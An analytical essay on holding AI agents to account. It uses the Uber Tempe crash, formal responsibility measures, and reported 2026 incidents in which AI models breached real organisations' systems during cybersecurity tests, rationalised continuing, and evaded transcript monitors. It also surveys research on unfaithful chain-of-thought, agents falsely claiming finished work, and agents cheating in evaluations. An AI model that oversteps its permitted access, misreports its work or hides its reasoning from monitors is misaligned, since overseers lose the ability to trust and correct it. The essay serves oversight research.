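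Vasquez spent 34 per cent of her driving time on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But its investigators found that people are generally very bad at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

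Even this record left a dispute over what Vasquez was looking at. The camera showed the direction of her gaze but not what she saw. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her account. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

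The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not assign blame, and federal law prohibits using its reports in a civil claim for damages, so the most thorough account of the crash could not be used to decide what anyone owed Herzberg's family.

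No court ruled on that question. Uber settled with the family within 11 days on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that she did not explain why.

Vasquez's case took much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions, such as putting a second employee in the car. Both statements are consistent with the NTSB's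 findings.

Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests in the state, and before the company resumed testing elsewhere, it restored the second crew member, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In terms of Schillemans's three phases, the information was excellent and the company changed its practices, but no public hearing required its managers to justify relying so heavily on one driver.

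The Tempe crash is an example of a moral crumple zone, though an imperfect one, because Vasquez could have watched the road and so had real control. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to perform badly, removed the colleague who might have helped her, and seldom checked how she was coping. The crash fits the gap that Matthias described poorly, since people had decided how the software would treat a reclassified object and when it would brake, and investigators could trace the danger to those decisions. Prosecutors had good reason to charge Vasquez, but the record shows no obvious reason why she alone should have faced criminal charges.

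### Seeing without acting

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and the media, warn against assuming that people who can see into a system can also understand and govern it. Information does little for people who have no power to act on it, and seeing a program's internal workings may not explain what it does among the people who use it. They recommend examining the whole system of people and machines, not only the software. In Tempe, the software's data would show that the pedestrian was misclassified, but an investigator would have to look elsewhere to learn about the missing crew member.

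Uber's managers had the power to act but did little with what they could see. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. But Uber said its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report about a particular driver, and nobody had reported Vasquez.

The accounting scholar Michael Power makes a related criticism of audits. Auditors often lack the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they check whether an organisation has procedures for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the evidence that auditors want, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people without revealing much. Uber's drug-testing policy would have satisfied such an auditor, because it required tests before employment, at random and after accidents. But Vasquez had taken none of these tests, and her supervisor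 did not ask her to take one at the scene.

Measuring conduct can also make it worse. California requires companies to report how often their self-driving software disengages, leaving a person to drive. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could lower its figure by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. Similarly, if auditors at the retailer counted the share of large refunds with an approval on file, a manager could reach 100 per cent by approving the whole queue every morning without reading it.

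Power's criticism applies to superficial audits more than to auditing itself. The NTSB's investigators checked the car's video against conditions on the road. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but when investigators went to the road at the same time of night, they found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. In a test there, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away. But the investigation took a federal agency about 20 months, and nobody will investigate a misdirected refund for that long.

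### A number for each party's responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to make the problem of many hands more precise. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the question of whether someone caused an outcome with the question of how close their act came to being decisive. If the act was one of the causes, its degree of responsibility is:

`1 / (k + 1)`

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this act alone. An act that was not a cause scores 0.

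In an 11–0 vote, no single voter could change the outcome. If five others switched sides, the vote would be 6–5, and any of the remaining six could reverse the outcome. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), each voter in a 1,001–0 vote has a degree of 1/501.

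Suppose the retailer requires one approval for a large refund, and three managers carelessly approve the $1,900 refund. Two of them would have to withhold approval before the third became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. With nine careless managers, it would be 1/9. The formula matches the intuition that each person is less responsible when more people take part, but it would also let a company lower everyone's score by adding approvers.

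The figures also need not add up to 1. The Tempe crash would probably not have happened if Vasquez had watched the road, if Uber had left Volvo's brakes on, or if Herzberg had crossed elsewhere. Each of these was decisive given the other two, so each scores 1. These equal scores cannot be used to explain why prosecutors charged only Vasquez, or to judge whether they were right to.

One reason is that the formula counts changes regardless of how hard they are to make or whose duty it was to make them. Keeping an automatic brake switched on and keeping a bored driver alert each count as one change. The formula can also fail to reflect differences in power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote on the same side. If the first voter could split the 1,000 votes evenly, the second would become decisive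 after one change, and so has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

The degree of responsibility also leaves out what each party knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet, though none of them knows which. All ten shoot with the same knowledge, but the one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0.

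Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations that the person considers possible, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. Now suppose the payments manager switched off the approval alerts, believing there was a 90 per cent chance that the payment system would block large refunds anyway. If it would, switching off the alerts made no difference. If it wouldn't, the manager's act was decisive:

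`0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1`

The manager's degree of blame is 0.1, but it would be 1 if the calculation used what the manager should have known after reading a report that there was no limit. Somebody has to decide which belief to use, and much of the dispute between the retailer and the manager would be about that choice. The calculation is still useful because it requires them to state what they think would have happened otherwise, and good records can help settle that.

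### Replies to the sceptics

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four. Their division helps to show where records and commitments can help:

| Gap | What is missing | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Records can expose negligence, but if there was none they cannot supply a culprit |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the system's behaviour to those it affects | Records of what the agent did and on what grounds |
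| Public accountability | A way for citizens to get an explanation from public bodies | Records, and a right to demand them |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and can carry them out | Commitments made in advance, with the means to keep them |

Matthias was mainly concerned with the first gap. The designers of logs and commitments mostly work on the other three, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

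Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding reasons, objecting and insisting on change, and that not all of them require the knowledge and control in Matthias's first premise. Some can even be directed at a machine, as when people correct its behaviour. His view fits the refund case well, since the customer can demand an explanation even if nobody at the retailer could have foreseen the mistake. It is less convincing for Sparrow's bombed soldiers. Their families could demand reasons and insist on changes, but they might reasonably feel that something was still missing if nobody was to blame for the deaths.

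John Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility and argues that some of them are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has to fail one of them, and may feel guilty for years. If a machine made the choice, the doctor might be spared that guilt. Danaher's argument applies only to tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. Paying the wrong customer is an ordinary mistake, so the argument doesn't cover it, but a company that wants to avoid blame has an incentive to describe such mistakes as hard choices.

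Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call a "blank check". This answers part of Sparrow's objection, since it is less unfair to punish an officer who volunteered. But it gives the officer no more control over the weapon, and it would be worthless if armies or companies could pay somebody unimportant to sign.

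Engineers prefer narrower promises, such as the duties that agents accept in advance under ADOPT. If an Uber executive had formally accepted the duty to check the cabin videos every week, prosecutors and Herzberg's family would have had somebody else to question. But Uber had already clearly assigned the driver the duty to watch the road. ADOPT would allow a backup driver to ask for a second person in the car, but Uber could have refused, and the driver, unlike a software agent, might have needed the job.

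## Do investigators find out from the logs what agents did?

Everybody at the scene of the Tempe crash knew that something had gone wrong, so investigators only had to explain it. But an agent's mistake may leave no sign except a few lines in a log that nobody has read. If the support agent had refunded the customer twice for the sofa, she might have kept quiet, and the retailer would have learned of the mistake only by checking its records. People who want to base accountability on records assume that somebody will find the right lines and understand them while it still matters.

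In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests. In one case, it had held the transcript for about seven months before discovering the access.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

The tests measured how well a model could break into a computer network. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew about the mistake.

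Anthropic began looking for incidents only because a competitor had announced one. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

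The incidents took about a day to find once someone looked. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss six runs in 141,006. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six.

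The July search was incomplete too. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Employees came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, because Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude, and four known incidents are too few to test the search well. Even if they were a random sample, finding all four would be compatible with the search missing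 about half of such incidents.

The delay between incident and discovery varied a great deal:

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to outside systems | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the incidents reported in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | 18 July | 24 July | Six days |

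The date of 18 July comes from outside Anthropic. The company's first account did not name the package, but someone called Boyd identified it. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, checked this identification against the public records of PyPI, the library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI had quarantined the harmful package within 18 minutes of its publication, but Anthropic took six days to learn that its own test had produced it.

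Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates this activity to 25 to 28 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and later traced 19 unsanctioned actions to 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

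Scientific American credits general monitoring of network traffic with raising the alarm. AISI was already watching that traffic and did not have to read what the agents had written. But it also had more problems to notice than Anthropic did, since about one run in 12 went wrong.

METR's investigation could show whether Anthropic missed anything else. Under their agreement, METR's staff can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

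### Two explanations of the same transcripts

Anthropic's posts of 30 July and 9 September largely agree on what the models did but explain it differently. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The instructions had ruled out internet access, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real.

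By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a security failure and a problem with the models' conduct. In September it withdrew the July explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly.

Much of the evidence for the harsher explanation was already in the July post. Mythos 5 first wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the internet was not real. In all four runs that affected the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. A careful reader could have reached the September conclusion in July, but a reader in September could still put more weight on the misleading instructions. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

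The main change was in Anthropic's method. In July, it had relied heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, which may not be true. By September, it had also rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. When it repeatedly reran the moment when the newest model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. The original transcript was accurate, but it may have recorded a lucky outcome, and nobody could have learned that from the transcript alone.

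Anthropic had to correct even simple facts in the September post a day later. The post originally said that PyPI took about 90 minutes to remove the package and that one model got into several neighbouring systems. The corrected version says that the removal took less than an hour and that the model got into one system.

Anthropic could run its experiments because it had both the transcripts and the models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misconduct, explains that such experiments matter because the same action can have many possible motives. It lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent cause. To repeat an incident, investigators need at least the full message history and a copy of the files from the time. Even then, they may not be able to repeat it exactly if the agent used live outside services.

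*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies also keep documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. That would have helped here, because a reader of the transcripts could tell a real company from an invented one only if they knew how Irregular had set up the test.

### An incident too large to read

The attack on Hugging Face was much harder to investigate. Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. The three could not have read them all in that time, so they spent about $400,000 in computing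 credits on AI agents that did most of the reading.

The records didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every falsification the investigators found was small and obvious. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. Other investigators could use the same check wherever two sets of records ought to match.

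The investigation was weaker where it relied on AI analysts, which produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Wijk and colleagues also had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so they could not rerun it as Anthropic had rerun Claude. But their account improved as they got more data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, and they substantially revised their report after each of two further visits.

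### Finding the agent at fault

The retailer will probably never deal with 1,200 agents, but even two can leave a dispute about which one went wrong. Computer scientists call settling this automatically "failure attribution". Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. At best, automated methods named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

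The scores differ partly because an agent acts many times during a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. In the case of the misdirected refund, a program that blamed the support agent for closing the return at 14:03 would name the right agent but miss the payment a minute earlier. With only two agents to choose from, it could also name the right one half the time by guessing.

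Newer methods do better. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) outperformed methods that use language models at finding the step in Who&When, and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them. Another approach, AgenTracer, trains a model on about 2,500 labelled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). But *DCFA* (September 2026) still describes existing methods as shallow and prone to get worse on long records. This weakness on long records matters for real investigations, since the three transcripts that Anthropic studied most closely each contained about 1,300 to 2,100 actions.

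The agents in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how well today's strongest models could analyse today's logs. A more basic difficulty, which better models will not remove, is that researchers define the responsible step in different ways. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable.

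Suppose the carrier's agent did send the wrong order number at 13:58. If it had sent the right one, the support agent would have paid the right customer, so the carrier's agent is at fault under the correction test. But the support agent could still have checked the customer's receipt or asked an employee for approval. The failure became inevitable only when the money left at 14:02, so the support agent is at fault under the inevitability test. Two programs could therefore apply different tests correctly to the same perfect log and assign fault to different companies.

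*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one run may pass the correction test. *ASCon* (2026) instead has programs identify every faulty agent, its faulty steps and the type of failure. This would be more useful to the retailer and the carrier, who may have to share the loss.

All these tests start with a run known to have failed, whereas Anthropic first had to find seven such runs among 481 million transcripts.

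### False alarms when mistakes are rare

A program that reviews logs can classify nearly all of them correctly even when nearly all the ones it flags are false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer's agents handle 1,000,000 refunds a year and send 100 of them to the wrong customer. A program that reviews every log flags 90 per cent of the misdirected refunds and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore flags 90 misdirected refunds and 9,999 correct ones.

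The program catches 90 of the 100 mistakes. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 correct refunds, which is 9,999. The chance that a flagged refund really went to the wrong customer is therefore:

`90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%`

The retailer could run a second program on the flagged refunds before an employee sees them. If it has the same error rates, and an employee spends five minutes on each refund that is still flagged, the results are:

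| | One program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds for an employee to check | 10,089 | 181 |
| Of these, really misdirected | 90 (0.9%) | 81 (45%) |
| Misdirected refunds missed | 10 | 19 |
| Employee's time | 841 hours | 15 hours |

The second program makes the work manageable but misses nine more mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the two programs make errors independently. If both misread the same kinds of harmless log, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

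Anthropic's numbers were more extreme, with only seven relevant runs in 481 million transcripts. A program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the transcripts would raise about 4.8 million false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's search flagged 1.9 per cent, or 9.2 million, though many of those probably came from agents that were allowed to use the internet. One person spending a minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would have needed about 77 years to review them, so Anthropic had little choice but to give the job to Claude.

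Automated reviewers also miss cases, sometimes for reasons that are hard to predict. Anthropic tested how a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event would have handled three of the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions.

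Removing the reasoning would have had the opposite effect with the third model. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only that model's actions, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not eventually written about the harm it had caused. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but it would pay for two reviews and get more false alarms.

People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic's August post describes human reviewers who treated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left some of those tasks in use for too long. An employee who has just checked hundreds of correct refunds might easily dismiss a warning about a misdirected one.

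The retailer can find this particular mistake more easily by comparing the account that received each refund with the account that paid for the order. This requires no judgement and should catch nearly all 100 mistakes, but somebody has to think of the comparison first. Anthropic, for example, had not expected its models to have internet access, and until July it had no reason to search for such access.

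### Measuring discovery with planted incidents

The known cases are all incidents that somebody eventually found, so they are little help in estimating how many remain undiscovered. A company could measure this by having outsiders plant harmless, realistic incidents in its logs without telling the reviewers when or what kind. The outsiders would record how many the reviewers found, how long each one took, and how much work went into false alarms. Some incidents should resemble past ones and others should be new. A few should involve missing or falsified entries, since the Hugging Face investigators had to deal with both.

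Such a test does not need to be large. If reviewers found 45 of 50 planted incidents, the company could be fairly confident that their true detection rate for incidents of that kind was between 78 and 97 per cent. How quickly reviewers need to find an incident depends on what is at stake. Seven months would be far too slow for a retailer with five days to pay its customer.

A different test could show whether investigators can also work out why an agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes giving them two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake. The paper describes a trial of a rough version, in which an agent has to repay a friend. One model has a hidden instruction to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other has only seen the wrong address and pays it in good faith. The payment records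 would look the same, and a successful investigation would incriminate the first model and clear the second.

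## Can an agent's own explanation be believed?

The quickest way to find out why the support agent paid the wrong customer is to ask it. It would give a reason within seconds, perhaps that the carrier's report named the other customer's order and the refund was nearly overdue. Logs seldom contain such reasons, and the debating phase of accountability is largely about them. A true answer could save an investigator days of work, but a plausible but false one could lead the retailer to blame the wrong company.

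### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren want agents themselves to act as account-givers and account-takers. They agree with Chopra and Singh that norms and commitments matter but consider them insufficient. A commitment can establish that a robot owed somebody a delivery, but not what the robot should record on the way, how much of the record it should show the operator, or how it should respond if the operator wants to know more. They also want more than the Turin group's account templates, which assume that agents see a task the same way and that one list of events will answer the account-taker's question. Agents from different organisations may differ in their knowledge, plans and rules, so they may need a longer conversation to find out where they disagree.

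In their earthquake scenario, a delivery is late, and the delivery robot says a rescue robot was in the way. The operator checks this excuse by asking the rescue robot what it was doing there, and changes the rule on requesting maps because of the delay. The operator then orders the mapping drones to fly more often for a week and postpone their maintenance checks. The next day the temperature drops, and a drone runs out of battery and falls. The operator's supervisor learns that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country, and the operator corrects the check on every drone. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working for lack of maintenance. This time the operator has to answer for the failure, and the supervisor adds a rule that operators must consult a technician before they reduce maintenance.

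To take part in such exchanges, an agent would need different abilities at different stages:

| Stage | What the agent must be able to do | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Choose a plan it could later defend, such as one that follows best practice | Plan to compare the carrier's report with the customer's receipt |
| During the task | Record the situation at each decision, the options, the reasons for its choice and the result | Store both order numbers and note that it could have waited for approval |
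| Afterwards, as account-giver | Pick out the relevant part of the record and answer "why" and "what if" questions | Explain why it did not wait, and what it would have done if the numbers had differed |
| Afterwards, as account-taker | Decide whether an inquiry is worth its cost, judge the answers and choose a remedy | Ask the carrier's agent where it got the order number, and require a check in future |

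Whether to hold an inquiry depends on what is at stake. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 31, it is hardly worth asking why unless the passenger missed an expensive flight. Each new rule adopted as a remedy also adds work for everyone it covers.

Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, not a working system. They suggest that language models might advise on debates, judgments and remedies, and they list several things to test, including "account soundness", or whether an account really explains what happened. For agents built on language models, much of the rest of the agenda depends on account soundness, because a language model has to compose its explanation, whereas a conventional program can report which of its rules applied.

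### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider such an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, even if it leaves out the rest of the computation. They found that 217 of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 treated written reasoning as a true account of what a model was doing, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

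Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, set the pattern for many later tests. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that included it. When models were trained further and learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

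Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A customer who sees only the support agent's reply may therefore miss an influence that the retailer could find in the stored reasoning. These percentages are approximate, because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

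Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but the support agent gets much of its information from tools, such as the carrier's reports and the order database. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a model saw evidence of the user's political views and then answered a question about a county's vote on resettling refugees. The evidence was worded the same way in the user's message and in a tool's output. When the answer followed the user's views, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

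All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points. The experiment concerned political and ethical preferences, not order numbers, but it suggests that a support agent's reasoning may be least informative about the inputs that decide a refund dispute.

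Hint tests may make written reasoning look worse than it is, according to a warning cited by Barez and colleagues, who still consider the remaining unfaithfulness dangerous. A model that can answer a quiz question without writing anything down has little need for accurate written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty. Matching a sofa to an order may take several written steps, but deciding not to wait for an employee takes hardly any. The agent's reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how it chose the account than to why it ignored the limit.

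The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

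`(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)`

If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 78 per cent with it, the score would be 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

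However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

### False reports of finished work

An agent's statements about its actions are easier to check than its statements about its reasons, because tool records show what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and report how they did it. The files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle, and some contained planted defects. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other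 file.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Four-fifths of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates do not apply to all work by agents.

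Agents also make false reports in ordinary use, though less often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. Many of these claims accompany real work. For example, one agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for the previous version. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' complaints, 10.3 per cent of complaints were about agents that claimed actions they had not performed.

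Agents also state causes with too much confidence. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a challenge, Yang and colleagues found 25 causal explanations that went beyond the evidence. In one, a helper agent suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound, but the final report stated as fact that the component produced silence. The support agent could similarly turn a suspicion about the carrier's order number into a finding. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) adds that research agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict.

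Model developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. According to Smyth and colleagues, the same card reports that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's faults.

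Developers have made some progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was markedly more honest as an agent than its predecessors, and much less likely to keep quiet about flawed code. OpenAI attributed the false claims its o3 model made in 2025 to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, 93.6 per cent of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading. The new training did not solve the problem, though the rate might have been higher without it.

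None of this requires an intention to deceive, though some agents do seem to conceal what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list includes only known cases, so it does not show how common they are.

### Why a record made at the time is better evidence

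When someone asks the support agent about the payment, the agent writes a new text based on the conversation so far and cannot look up the calculations that produced the payment. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Anthropic notes that Opus 5 often says it cannot introspect reliably, but that statement is also based on introspection.

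By the time the retailer asks for an explanation, the agent may have read the customer's complaint, and the wording of the question may suggest an answer. An entry written at 14:02, before the complaint, cannot contain an excuse for it. The retailer can also prove that the entry has not changed since, while asking the agent again may produce a different explanation.

Even a record made at the time of an action may not include the agent's reasons. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems without breaking certain rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the written reasoning often did not discuss it. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for those attempts. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described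 them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

An explanation can still tell an investigator where to look. It may pick out one message among thousands, and it usually contains claims specific enough to be false. The retailer could check the support agent's explanation piece by piece:

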